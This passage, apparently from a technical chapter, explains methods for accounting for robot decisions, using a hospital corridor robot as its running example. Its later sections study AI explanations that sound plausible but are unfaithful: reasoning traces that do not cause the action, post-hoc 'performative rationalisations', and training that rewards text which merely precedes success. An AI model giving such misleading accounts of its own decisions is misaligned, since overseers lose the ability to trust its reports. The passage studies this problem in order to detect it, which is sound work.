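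In the running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. In the original plan Jerry delivers both, which takes 20.003 units of time. Someone might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom passes it early on. The software creates a fact that becomes true only when Tom has loaded the pallet, and adds it to the goal. The new plan takes 23.502 units.

Two robots can't be at the same shelf at once, so in the new plan Jerry waits about 11 time units until Tom has left the shelf where Jerry has to unload. The software highlights only the actions that differ between the plans, so the asker has to work out this reason from the timings. To answer the nurse's question, an engineer would forbid the robot from stopping and require it to alert staff and go on. That plan would score −29.5. The medicine would arrive on time, but the person on the floor would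 wait for staff without the robot.

Before building this, Krarup and colleagues studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 people with no background in planning animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, lorries and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, which the researchers sorted into types. The table groups the three types about timing together, and the corridor versions are added for illustration.

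| Type of question | Number | A corridor version |
|---|---|---|
| Why do this rather than not do it? | 75 | Why did the robot stop? |
| Why do this rather than that other action? | 35 | Why did it stop rather than alert staff and go on? |
| Why not do this? | 17 | Why didn't it call anyone? |
| Why do things in this order? | 10 | Why did it go to the laboratory before the ward? |
| Why at this time rather than another? | 14 | Why did it set off after the drug round had begun? |
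| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | How does it detect people? |

The software can handle 151 of the questions (90%), which is every type except the last. Krarup and colleagues conclude that people's questions about plans are mostly contrastive, but that depends partly on how they sorted the questions. The largest group includes questions that mentioned no alternative, for which the researchers supplied "rather than not doing it". Only 35 questions named another action that the participant had expected. The instructions for two of the three animations also told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, although the third animation, which had no such restriction, produced nearly the same pattern. Nurses beside a robot that won't move would probably ask more questions about its battery than these participants did.

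An action forced into a plan may serve no purpose in it. When someone asks why Tom doesn't prepare a certain shelf, the planner sends Tom to prepare it and then carries on much as before, so the person learns only that Tom could have prepared it. Similarly, the corridor robot could satisfy the requirement "alert staff" by sending the alert and then stopping anyway, so the engineer has to rule out stopping as well.

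Planners also often settle for a workable plan instead of searching for the best one, so the forced plan may look worse than necessary or turn out better than the original. If a complaint leads to a better plan, Krarup and colleagues think the system should acknowledge that the plan is better and explain why.

Sometimes the planner finds no plan for the alternative that a person asks about. The alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. Krarup and colleagues only report the failure. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) tries to tell these cases apart for systems that combine separate choices with continuously changing quantities, such as a robot's position or battery charge. No algorithm can decide in every such case whether a plan exists, so Sarwar uses a bounded analysis of the states that the system can reach,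 which can show for some problems that there is no plan. The difference matters to a hospital because the remedy when the robot had no way round differs from the remedy when the program failed to find one.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of causal explanation in robots, places the work of Krarup and colleagues on the top rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which covers questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This placement seems generous because replanning starts from the situation before the action and uses nothing observed afterwards. It shows what the robot would have planned, but not how events would have turned out.

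### Searching the model for causes

When thresholds or replanning are used to explain a choice, a person decides what to vary. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) describes a systematic search of the model instead. The calculation behind the policy is drawn as a causal graph, in which features of the situation, rewards, probabilities and the values of later states lead to the chosen action. An algorithm then looks for the entries that caused the choice. These are causes within the calculation, so the graph can show that the robot stopped because its estimate was 0.7, but not whether anyone fell.

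Roughly, an entry counts as a cause if giving it another value would have changed the action. The algorithm may change other entries first, as long as those changes alone do not affect the action. This lets it find combinations such as the estimate of 0.68 with the delay cost of 20.5, which the table of thresholds did not show.

When the entries are features of the situation, each cause also gets a responsibility score:

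ρ = (average share of the entry's possible values that change the action) ÷ (1 + β)

Here β is the number of other entries the algorithm had to alter, and the average is over the ways of altering them. A cause that works only together with one other change therefore has its score halved.

For example, a small version of the corridor case has two features. The fall estimate can be 0.05, 0.4 or 0.7, and the delivery can be urgent, with a delay cost of 20, or routine, with a delay cost of 5. The estimate was 0.7 and the delivery was urgent, so the robot stopped. With the delivery still urgent, it would have continued at an estimate of 0.05 and alerted staff at 0.4. Two of the three possible estimates change the action without any other change, so the estimate has a responsibility of 2/3.

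The urgency scores zero. The robot would also have stopped with a routine delivery, and lowering the estimate first isn't allowed, because that alone would end the stop. The zero makes sense, since the urgent antibiotic nearly prevented the stop rather than causing it. But the nurse would surely want to know about that effect, which a list of causes leaves out and the split by component shows as −20.

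The result also depends on which values the engineer lets the algorithm try. If the possible estimates were 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, none would change the action, and the fall estimate would no longer count as a cause. Nashed and Goldman encounter the same problem in an example where they limit rewards to between −100 and 100. One destination's reward can't be identified as a cause, partly because it is already at the maximum.

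In that example, a robot on a grid turns left at a junction. If the algorithm searches the rewards, it identifies the rewards at two of the four destinations as causes. If it searches the probabilities, it identifies the chances of reaching particular squares after turning left or right. If it searches the future, it identifies the routes to a destination worth 80 points, even though turning left is most likely to lead to a destination worth −50. All three explanations are correct, but someone still has to choose among them.

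The search can also expose a badly written objective. When Nashed and Goldman gave the robot a small reward for repairing itself instead of a small penalty, one of the two destinations stopped being a cause, because the robot would have kept going for repairs and never reached that destination.

Nashed and Goldman showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. Participants ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre by preference, four from the causal method and three from older methods. Within each kind of explanation, people preferred the causal version. For a move to the right, an older method's explanation might include only the car's position in the left lane. The causal version added that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

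But an older method that cited features of the situation ranked above the causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. An explanation's content seems to have mattered at least as much as how the researchers derived it. The nurse may prefer "someone seemed to be lying on the floor" to any explanation based on reward components. The study measured preference, though, and people may prefer an explanation without understanding the decision any better. A later journal version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), reports two user studies that again found a strong preference for the causal explanations.

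The exact search works for decisions that look a limited number of steps ahead, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the model. For larger or open-ended problems, Nashed and Goldman shrink the graph or try only a sample of the possible values. The method in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) needs no causal graph, only a model that predicts what may happen next. It uses the model to sample many alternative sequences of events and rank the likely causes of a decision. This might suit a robot in a crowded corridor, where no designer could write out people's movements as a graph.

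### A surgical planner on a training task

*Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, 2020) describes a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot that uses a readable planner to do the peg-and-ring exercise, in which trainee surgeons place coloured rings on pegs of the same colour. Neither of the robot's two arms can reach everything, so one sometimes has to pass a ring to the other.

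The planner uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming. Its rules list each action with its precondition and effect. For example, an arm must be at a ring to grasp it, and afterwards it holds the ring. Other rules forbid actions such as grasping with a closed gripper, moving a ring that is on a peg without first extracting it, or placing a ring on an occupied peg. From these rules and the positions that a camera reports, the planner works out the shortest sequence of actions. In one trial, rings of the wrong colour occupied the pegs, and the planner moved one of them to a spare grey peg first. Nobody had written that step into the program, but it can be explained by the rule against placing a ring on an occupied peg.

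A separate module monitors the execution. If a ring falls, a peg turns out to be occupied or the camera loses track of a ring, the module stops the movement, sends a failure message and requests a new plan. In one trial, the robot failed to grasp the yellow ring, and the module sent the message "ring fallen". The robot then planned again and recovered.

Ginesi and colleagues' explanations consist of these messages, the planned actions and the facts that the planner treated as true at each step. A supervising surgeon could use them to follow what the robot was doing and why it changed its plan. They don't explain why the robot chose one ring rather than another, and Ginesi and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone. The planner could probably support explanations of such choices, since planning took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in the three scenarios tested. An engineer could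 use Krarup and colleagues' approach, adding the surgeon's alternative as another rule and solving the problem again almost at once.

The rules determine which ring an arm moves and where, but the arm's path imitates recordings of three people who operated the robot by hand, so a surgeon couldn't use the rules to find out why the instrument swung so close to a peg. The facts the rules rely on can also be wrong. Ginesi and colleagues report occasional vision errors caused by the lighting and the small scale. They acknowledge that peg-and-ring isn't a proper surgical task. Rings are rigid and easy to tell apart by colour, and it would be much harder to define "reachable" or "occupied" in living tissue.

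### When the asker's model needs correcting

People sometimes object to a robot's decision because their model of the task differs from the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish this from the case in which the asker has the right model but can't do the calculation. A threshold or a forced plan may be enough when only the calculation is the problem. When the models differ, the explainer has to change the asker's model, which researchers call model reconciliation. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's choice the best one in the asker's model too.

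Suppose the nurse believes that an alert from a robot always brings someone within a minute. She would then put the harm after a fall at 20, not 40, if the robot alerts staff. Alerting would score 0.7 × −20 − 1.5 = −15.5, far better than the −28.5 for stopping, so the stop looks like a mistake to her. She needs to hear that the designers assumed a longer wait; explaining the robot's arithmetic won't help. With that one correction, she would also score stopping one point better than alerting.

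She may also believe that false alarms have no downside. The smallest correction doesn't address that belief, because the belief doesn't affect the comparison between stopping and alerting. She would accept this decision but might still misjudge the next one.

In early work on the method, the explainer already knew the asker's model. In a hospital, someone would have to find out what the nurse believes, most simply by asking her. Several sets of corrections may also be equally small, and Chakraborti and colleagues report that people don't value them equally. The corrections can concern aims as well as facts. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a framework called RARE, whose explanations lead human collaborators to update their idea of what earns a reward. Baier and colleagues find that researchers have so far done very little with model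 reconciliation for robots that learn by trial and error.

The method is biased toward the robot's model, which it treats as the one to adopt. If alerts on this ward do bring someone within a minute, the designers are wrong, and a well-constructed explanation could talk the nurse out of a correct belief. Krarup and colleagues are more careful. They do not assume that either the planner's model or the user's is correct, and they accept that a user may rightly reject every plan on offer. An explainer who finds a disagreement about response times should check the ward's actual response times before correcting anyone.

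The asker may also know about something that the robot's model has no entry for. For example, a visitor might already have been helping the person on the floor. Rerunning the planner with a different threshold or a forced plan would not reveal this, because every rerun uses a model with only one person in it. Baier and colleagues list events that a system's model didn't capture among the field's open problems. The useful answer to the nurse is that the robot had no way to represent a visitor who was already helping.

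## Explaining a choice made by a learned controller

A neural network that turns camera images into actions has no separate number for the delay penalty, so an engineer can't raise it from 20 to 21 and see whether the robot still stops. The engineer can still run the network on altered images, study its past behaviour, or read any text it produced before acting.

Suppose such a network controls the corridor robot. It receives a camera image and a marker that shows whether the delivery is urgent, and it outputs one number for each action. The robot takes the action with the highest number. At 14:32:07, the network gave 0.46 to stopping, 0.44 to alerting staff and going on, and 0.10 to continuing. These numbers add up to 1, but none of them estimates the probability that someone has fallen.

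### Which parts of the image mattered

Feature attribution scores each part of a network's input by its influence on the output. One simple procedure needs only the saved image and a working copy of the network. An engineer covers a patch of the image with grey, runs the network again, notes how much the output changes, and repeats this for every other patch. A faster procedure uses the network's weights to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Both produce a saliency map, a copy of the image with the influential areas highlighted.

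LIME and SHAP are more elaborate. LIME covers many random combinations of patches and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP averages the effect of one patch over combinations of the others. *Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) lists both among the most popular explanation methods in machine learning.

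For the corridor image, covering one patch at a time might give these results.

| Patch covered | Stop | Alert and go on | Continue | Stop minus alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Torso | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Outstretched arm | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

The nurse asked why the robot stopped instead of alerting staff, so she needs to know what affected the gap between the numbers for those two actions. Covering the arm narrows the gap by 0.15, while covering the torso narrows it by 0.12. An engineer could therefore tell her, "The outstretched arm did the most to make the robot stop rather than alert staff." A map for the stopping number alone would highlight the torso, because covering it lowers that number by 0.36, far more than covering the arm does. But the torso mainly explains why the robot didn't drive on.

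The map doesn't show why the arm affected the network's output. Perhaps outstretched arms appeared in many training images of falls, or perhaps the network was responding to a bright sleeve. The grey patch can also make the map misleading, because the training images probably contained no grey squares, so the network's output may be erratic when one is present.

Baier and colleagues cite work from 2019 that applied attribution to policy networks, but developers of surgical robots have been slow to adopt the method. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, suggest adapting saliency maps from diagnostic imaging to show why a system chose a particular trajectory. They describe efforts to make surgical AI explainable as largely conceptual.

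### Fitting a simpler model to past behaviour

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the policy, and an engineer can build one without access to the network. The engineer starts with a log of many past situations and the action the robot took in each. The engineer describes each situation with features that people can read, such as the size and posture of the shape on the floor, because a decision tree based on raw pixels would be no easier to follow than the network. An algorithm then builds the tree by trying yes-or-no questions about these features and keeping the one that best separates the actions. It repeats this within each group until nearly all the actions in a group are the same or the tree reaches a size limit.

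Suppose the log contains 100 encounters with something on the floor, and the algorithm checks whether the shape was person-sized and, if so, whether it was lying flat.

| Group | Stopped | Alerted and went on | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not person-sized | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Person-sized, lying flat | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Person-sized, not lying flat | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The tree predicts the most common action in each group, so its prediction matches the robot's action in 91 of the 100 encounters. The explanation it gives the nurse would be, "The robot usually stops when a person-sized shape is lying flat on the floor."

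That describes how the robot usually behaves, but she asked about one afternoon. In four encounters, the robot alerted staff and went on even though a person-sized shape was lying flat, and the tree doesn't show how those encounters differed from hers. The corridor may have been busier then, but if nobody recorded how busy it was, the tree can't include it. A larger tree might match all 100 encounters, but it would be harder to read, and its extra branches might fit only those particular exceptions. With access to the network, the engineer could instead generate many slight variations of the 14:32:07 scene and fit a small tree to the network's responses. That tree would describe the network's behaviour near that one decision, but could be quite wrong about other scenes.

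Baier and colleagues list alternatives to trees, including 2017 work on rules that summarise a whole policy and 2021 work on fitting finite-state machines to a learned policy. A finite-state machine is a diagram of modes and the events that switch the robot from one to another. It suits a robot that stops, waits and then leaves, whereas a tree like the one above treats each moment separately. Baier and colleagues also list 2018 work on learning the policy as a readable program from the start, which makes a surrogate unnecessary.

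### The smallest change that alters the action

An engineer found the thresholds of the explicit corridor model by solving equations. A network offers no such equations, so the engineer has to search for an altered situation x′ that is as close as possible to the real situation x but leads to the alternative action a′. One common way is to minimise

d(x, x′) + λ · loss(π(x′), a′)

Here d measures how far the altered situation is from the real one, π(x′) is the network's output for the altered situation, and the loss is large when that output favours an action other than a′. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching a′. The result might let an engineer tell the nurse, "The robot would have alerted staff and gone on if the person had been sitting up."

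Searching over raw pixels may not produce as useful an explanation. Networks can change their output after changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice, and telling the nurse that 40 pixels should have been slightly greener wouldn't help her. It makes more sense to vary features that people can understand, such as posture or distance, and use a simulator to produce an image for each variation.

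Love and colleagues search over readable features. Their system decides whose attention a robot should try to attract in a public space. A feature counts as a "critical influence" if changing it alone always produces a decision that fits the question. If the feature has categories, switching to any other category must produce such a decision. If it is a measurement such as distance, there must be a threshold beyond which every value produces one.

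In the trial, a camera at the end of an office hallway stood in for the robot, and at one moment the system chose to attract the attention of person C. When the researchers asked only why it did this, the search returned 11 explanations, including that C was more than 1.25 metres away. Asking why it hadn't chosen person A reduced the list to two explanations, that A wasn't in a group with the robot and that A's engagement score was below 0.75. But changing either fact would have made the system maintain or recapture A's attention, because A would already have been interacting with it. When the researchers asked why the system hadn't tried to attract A's attention as it had C's, the search found no single change that would have made it do so. It then found pairs of explanations, such as that A wasn't walking towards the camera and wasn't looking at it much.

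The search also accounts for how features affect each other. The engagement score is the amount of mutual gaze divided by the distance, up to a maximum of 1, so moving a person closer raises it. Changing the distance without updating the score would test a situation that can't occur. The corridor's features are linked in a similar way, since a person who sits up takes up less of the floor.

Love and colleagues tried this procedure on a decision module made of simple rules, which they could rerun directly. It needs only a way to compute the decision for an altered situation and a model of how the features are connected, so it should also work on a neural network. The difficult part would be building that model of the features for a busy ward.

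### Asking a language model for the reasons

Gebellí and colleagues' patrol robot passes a summary of its last five minutes to a language model, a method that has become easy to set up. The model takes the log and a question and returns a paragraph in ordinary language. For the corridor robot, it might be, "The robot stopped because someone appeared to have fallen, and it stayed to keep them safe until help arrived."

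This is the most natural sentence so far, but it has the weakest connection to the network. If the log contains only the image and the three numbers, then "appeared to have fallen" is the language model's interpretation of the image, and the purpose of keeping someone safe isn't in the log at all. The language model has no access to the network's weights, so it writes what would usually explain such a stop. It would probably write much the same if the network had reacted to a reflection on a wet floor.

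Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability in the Era of Foundation Models*, warn that large general-purpose models produce fluent, persuasive explanations that are often generic. They argue that explanations generated afterwards can work as "performative rationalisations" instead of holding anyone to account. In one of their examples, a robot moves back and says, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." If the robot has misread a neurodivergent person's gaze or way of speaking, the explanation repeats the mistake and makes it sound considerate. This is a position paper without an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

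A hospital could reduce the risk by instructing the language model to report only what the log contains, with a time for each entry, and to label anything else as a guess. The nurse would then read that the network gave 0.46 to stopping and 0.44 to alerting staff, and that the log contains no reason for the choice. She could check all of this against the log, although it would tell her less than she hoped.

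### Text that comes before the action

Some vision-language-action models generate a written reasoning trace before they move. The trace looks like better evidence than a rationale written afterwards, because it existed when the robot acted. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes an early version. The model restates the task, lists a plan and works out which step comes next. It then produces a simple movement command such as "move left", the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image, and finally the action. A trace from the corridor robot might read, "A person is lying on the floor. Next step: stop and stay with them."

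Recordings of people operating robots rarely include the operators' reasons, so researchers usually have another model write the training text. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini videos of demonstrations and the overall instruction. Gemini divided each demonstration into steps, wrote a one-sentence plan for each and marked when the step ended, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The training text is therefore itself a post-hoc explanation, written by a model that had video of the operator's movements but not the operator's reasons, and the robot learns to produce the same kind of text. Checking by hand becomes impractical at a larger scale, and *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) treats errors in such automatic labels as inevitable.

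Training then adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = λ₁ · text error + λ₂ · action error

The text error is high when the network gives a low probability to the written plan, and the action error is high when its movements differ from the operator's. The network receives both the camera image and the text when it generates an action, but the sum of these errors doesn't require the action to depend on the text. The network can therefore learn to produce the words "person on the floor" from the image, and separately learn to stop based on the image. The words would come before the action and fit it, but deleting them wouldn't change it. In other networks, the action may depend heavily on the text. We can't tell which kind of network a robot has from the order in which the text and action appear.

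Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, found that some of the benefit of reasoning text can come from training on it. In one variant, they left the text out of a random part of the training examples and then ran the trained robot without generating any. It succeeded about 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks, roughly as often as the version that wrote out its reasoning. With real robots, the version that generated text still did best. Replacing the text with meaningless filler didn't help at all in simulation, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Running without the text also made the robot about three times as fast, which gives a manufacturer a good reason to turn text generation off, and the log would then contain no record of the reasoning.

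A trace can also describe something the robot doesn't do. In Wu and colleagues' example, the text describes picking up the soup, but the arm takes the cream cheese. They call this a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness" (CoT stands for chain of thought), meaning that the action doesn't achieve what the text describes. Even when the action does achieve it, the text may not be the cause, because the robot can do what the text describes for some other reason. To reduce mismatches, they generate several possible movements, simulate the outcome of each, and have a vision-language model choose the one that best fits the text. The text then helps cause the action, since a different text could lead to a different choice.

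Newer methods make traces harder to interpret. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) describes training on synthetic reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning that adjusts the text and the actions together, mainly to improve task success. Such training could favour any text that tends to precede success, whether or not it gives the reason for the action. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) describes a model that plans in an internal numerical form that it can put into words, so the readable text is a translation of the plan. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) tries to identify which reasoning helps predict the action, because the quality of synthetic traces is otherwise hard to verify.

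### When one network gives another its orders

The surgical robot SRT-H, which completed its 17 tasks on all eight pig gallbladders in the Johns Hopkins experiment, uses a high-level network that plans in language and a low-level network that generates the instruments' paths (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, 2025). According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level network outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag. The low-level network receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise.

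The tasks cover only the clipping and cutting phase of the operation. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube, usually the duct, and cuts it. It then clips and cuts the right tube, usually the artery, in the same way. Each return to the starting position after a clip or cut counts as a separate task.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave the demonstrations; neither was a surgeon. For most clips and cuts, they did not fully close the clip or the scissors, so that they could repeat the action on the same tissue. They also recorded recoveries from bad instrument positions. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery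 crossing the duct.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the experiment, reports that the high-level network processes the five latest camera frames and issues new outputs every three seconds, while the low-level network generates about two seconds of movement at a time. It lists the high-level network's accuracy as 97% for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for the corrective instruction, which the network selects from 18 kinds of movement. The summary also gives 17 hours of recordings and about 16,000 sequences, less than Hansen and colleagues report, so its other numbers may not be exact either. A person still loaded the clips and changed the instruments.

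Suppose a surgeon asks why the right arm suddenly moved sideways. If the log shows that the flag was true and the corrective instruction was "move right arm to the right", then the high-level network commanded that movement. This is stronger evidence than a reasoning trace, because the instruction is the only thing that passes from the high-level network to the low-level network, which controls the arm. But the low-level network also receives camera images, and might sometimes move the arm based on the images regardless of the instruction. The log has to include the flag as well as both instructions, because without the flag, someone could explain the movement with an instruction that the low-level network never received.

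*SutureBot* (2025) describes a trial of a stitching robot in which a human operator issued the instructions instead of the high-level network, with similar results. The operator was presumably aiming for the same steps, so the trial doesn't show what the low-level network would do with an unexpected instruction. Since instructions can come from a person as well as from the high-level network, the log should record who or what issued them.

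The instruction doesn't explain why the high-level network chose it. The demonstrations partly explain a routine step, since the third clip follows the second because the demonstrators always worked in that order. But Hansen and colleagues took the task labels from the recordings' folder names, which don't include a reason for the step. When the network orders a correction or the wrong step, the sequence it learned doesn't explain the choice. An engineer would have to apply attribution or a counterfactual search to the five camera frames. The instruction also doesn't explain the details of the movement, such as why a clip closed exactly where it did.

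With this design, the corridor robot's high-level network would issue the order "stop and stay with the person", and the explanation for the nurse would be, "The robot stopped because its planning network ordered it to stop and stay." She would then have to ask why the network issued that order.

*SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges. A vision-language model chooses only among movements that the robot has already learned. An operator writes the model's instructions beforehand, including the preferred strategies, the visual check for each movement and what to do if a check fails. An investigator who finds a failed check in the log can look up the prescribed recovery. If the robot carried out that recovery, its response was correct under the instructions, although the model could have chosen it for a reason other than the written rule.

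### Choosing a method

What an investigator can use depends mainly on access.

| Access | What an engineer can do | What the nurse might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Network and log | Rerun the saved image with patches covered or the scene altered | "It would have alerted staff if the person had been sitting up." |
| Log only | Read any orders or traces, or fit a surrogate | "It usually stops for person-sized shapes lying flat." |
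| Network only | Run it on a reconstruction of the scene | "In a scene like that one, it stops." |
| Neither | Question witnesses and stage similar encounters | "It stopped, and we can't tell you why." |

When both are available, the choice of method should depend on the question. A counterfactual search suits the nurse, because she has a particular alternative in mind. Attribution is more useful to an engineer who suspects that a reflection or a sleeve misled the network. A surrogate is more useful to a manager who wants to know how the robot generally behaves around people on the floor. If the robot has a high-level network that issues orders, reading those orders first takes little time and shows which network to examine. A language model is best used only to put the other methods' findings into plain words.

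Most hospitals probably won't have a copy of the network, since the manufacturer controls the software. When they buy the robot, they could ask for the right to have saved images rerun on the version that was in use when the images were taken. Without that right, a hospital can still put a dummy on the corridor floor and watch what the robot does, but an update may have changed the network since the original decision.

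## Testing whether an explanation matches how the robot decided

An engineer could now give the nurse several explanations of the learned corridor robot's action, from the influence of the outstretched arm to a language model's paragraph about keeping someone safe. They all sound reasonable, and the nurse can't tell from the wording which ones reflect what the network did. Engineers have several ways to test an explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the process that produced the action.

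Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds. Suppose the network stopped because of a reflection on the wet floor. "Someone seemed to have fallen" would be plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't match how the network decided. "A reflection set it off" would be faithful even if nobody on the ward believed it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that language models' explanations may become more plausible as the models improve without becoming more faithful. An auditor who trusts those explanations could be following what the researchers call a "fabricated paper trail".

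Fidelity is also independent of whether the robot was right. "It estimated a 70% chance of a fall" could accurately explain why the robot stopped even if nobody had fallen.

### Where a mismatch can arise

Anyone explaining a decision by the explicit corridor robot works from its decision model, the table of probabilities and scores. The explanation may misdescribe that model, and the model may differ from the software running on the day of the decision or from what actually happens in the corridor.

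| Gap | Corridor example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Between explanation and decision model | The explanation gives 0.5 as the threshold for stopping, but the model's threshold is 2/3 | Vary the fall estimate in the model and compare the actions |
| Between decision model and running software | The documentation gives a delay cost of 20, but a technician has set it to 15 on this ward | Recalculate the scores from the logged inputs and compare them with the logged scores |
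| Between decision model and world | The robot estimates 0.7, but only half of such shapes turn out to be fallen people | Compare past estimates with what staff found |

The technician's change would be easy to miss. Stopping beats alerting when 30 times the fall estimate exceeds the delay cost, so with a cost of 15 the robot stops at any estimate above 0.5. It would still stop at 0.7, so the logged action would look normal. The change would show only in the logged score for stopping, which would be −23.5 instead of −28.5. An engineer who worked from the documentation would wrongly tell the nurse that the robot would have alerted staff at any estimate below about 67%, because that is the threshold in the documented decision model, while the robot in her corridor uses 50%.

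A robot may also have an emergency brake that works independently of the decision model, for instance by cutting power to the wheels when a laser detects something within a metre. If the wheels slowed before the program issued "stop and stay", the brake probably caused the stop, so the scores don't explain it.

An error in the robot's model of the world doesn't make an explanation less faithful to how the robot decided, though the error may matter more to the hospital. Suppose staff look up 100 encounters with an estimate of about 70% and find that 50 involved a fall. The camera software is overconfident, and with an estimate of 50% the robot would have alerted staff and gone on. The 70% estimate still explains why it stopped. The investigator needs to report both the reason for the stop and the software's overconfidence.

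A learned controller has no separate decision model, so an engineer has to compare the explanation directly with the network.

### Comparing actions

The weakest useful test is to use the explanation as a policy and count how often it gives the same action as the robot. An explanation like "It stopped for safety" can't be tested this way, because nobody can tell from it what the robot would do in any other situation.

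Suppose an engineer describes the explicit corridor robot with a surrogate rule: stop if the fall estimate is at least 0.5, otherwise alert staff and go on. At an estimate of 0.7, the rule gives the right action. The table compares the rule with the robot over the whole range of estimates.

| Fall estimate | Robot | Surrogate | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/13 | Continue | Alert and go on | 7.7% |
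| 1/13 to 0.5 | Alert and go on | Alert and go on | 42.3% |
| 0.5 to 2/3 | Alert and go on | Stop | 16.7% |
| 2/3 to 1 | Stop | Stop | 33.3% |

If the estimates in the log are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the surrogate agrees with the robot in 75.6% of cases (42.3 + 33.3). If the robot saves a record only when it stops, every logged estimate lies above 2/3 and the agreement rises to 100%, although neither the surrogate nor the robot has changed. The rule "always stop" would also score 100% on that log. A manufacturer's agreement figure is therefore of little use without a description of the situations used to calculate it, which should include plenty in which the robot did something other than stop.

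The surrogate's errors are unevenly distributed, which the 75.6% figure doesn't show. The surrogate matches every stop, about 72% of the alerts and none of the cases in which the robot continues. The nurse wants to know why the robot stopped instead of alerting staff, but the surrogate gets that choice wrong for estimates between 0.5 and 2/3. At 0.6, for example, it predicts a stop, but the robot alerts staff and goes on. The surrogate would also mislead her about the decision at 14:32:07, because she would think the estimate of 0.7 was well above the threshold when it was only just above it.

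An engineer can compare a robot's written reasoning trace with its movements. Wu and colleagues, whose robot described the soup and took the cream cheese, found that mismatches between the two were the main problem. On simulated tasks like those in its training data, one version of their model wrote correct plans every time, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. With their method of choosing among ten simulated attempts, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. When they changed the background and camera viewpoint, it succeeded in only 45%, though this was still more than 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. A trace can therefore describe what the robot should have done even when the robot did something else. An investigator should check the trace against the logged movements before quoting it, and even a match wouldn't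 show that the text caused the movement.

### Checking the steps inside a trace

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to the steps within the text, using models that drive cars. The researchers began with 200 driving samples and two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. Both versions had learned from annotated demonstrations, and one had then gone through reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers measured how far each planned path was from an expert's.

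The version with the extra training often planned the better path even when its text was no better than the other's. Sometimes its path was better even though neither text fitted the scene, or even though the other version's text was better. Its sideways position on the road improved most reliably when its reasoning had also improved, so the two were related. But nobody altered the texts, so the comparison can't show whether they influenced the paths.

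Foutter and colleagues then define five checks. The description must fit the camera image, the justification must follow from the description, and the chosen manoeuvre must follow from the justification. The path must carry out the manoeuvre and fit the justification. A trace from the corridor robot might read, "A person is lying on the floor. They may be hurt and need someone to stay. Stop and stay." If the image shows a person on the floor and the wheels stop, the trace passes every check.

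A formal proof, which doesn't depend on the 200 samples, shows that if a model really reaches its action through its text, step by step, the text must pass these consistency checks, assuming a judge who makes no mistakes. But text can also pass when it played no part in the decision, since a network that wrote those three sentences may have stopped because of the image alone. An investigator can therefore use the checks to reject a trace as unfaithful, but a trace that passes may still be a rationalisation.

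After a driving model was trained on demonstrations, only 27.7% of its traces were consistent overall in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward from Pinocchio, a model trained to detect inconsistencies, raised it to 61.4%, but the path error was about 4% larger than with the accuracy reward alone. Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final traces, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini labels traces rather than better consistency. On 100 traces that four people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

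### Predicting what the robot would do next time

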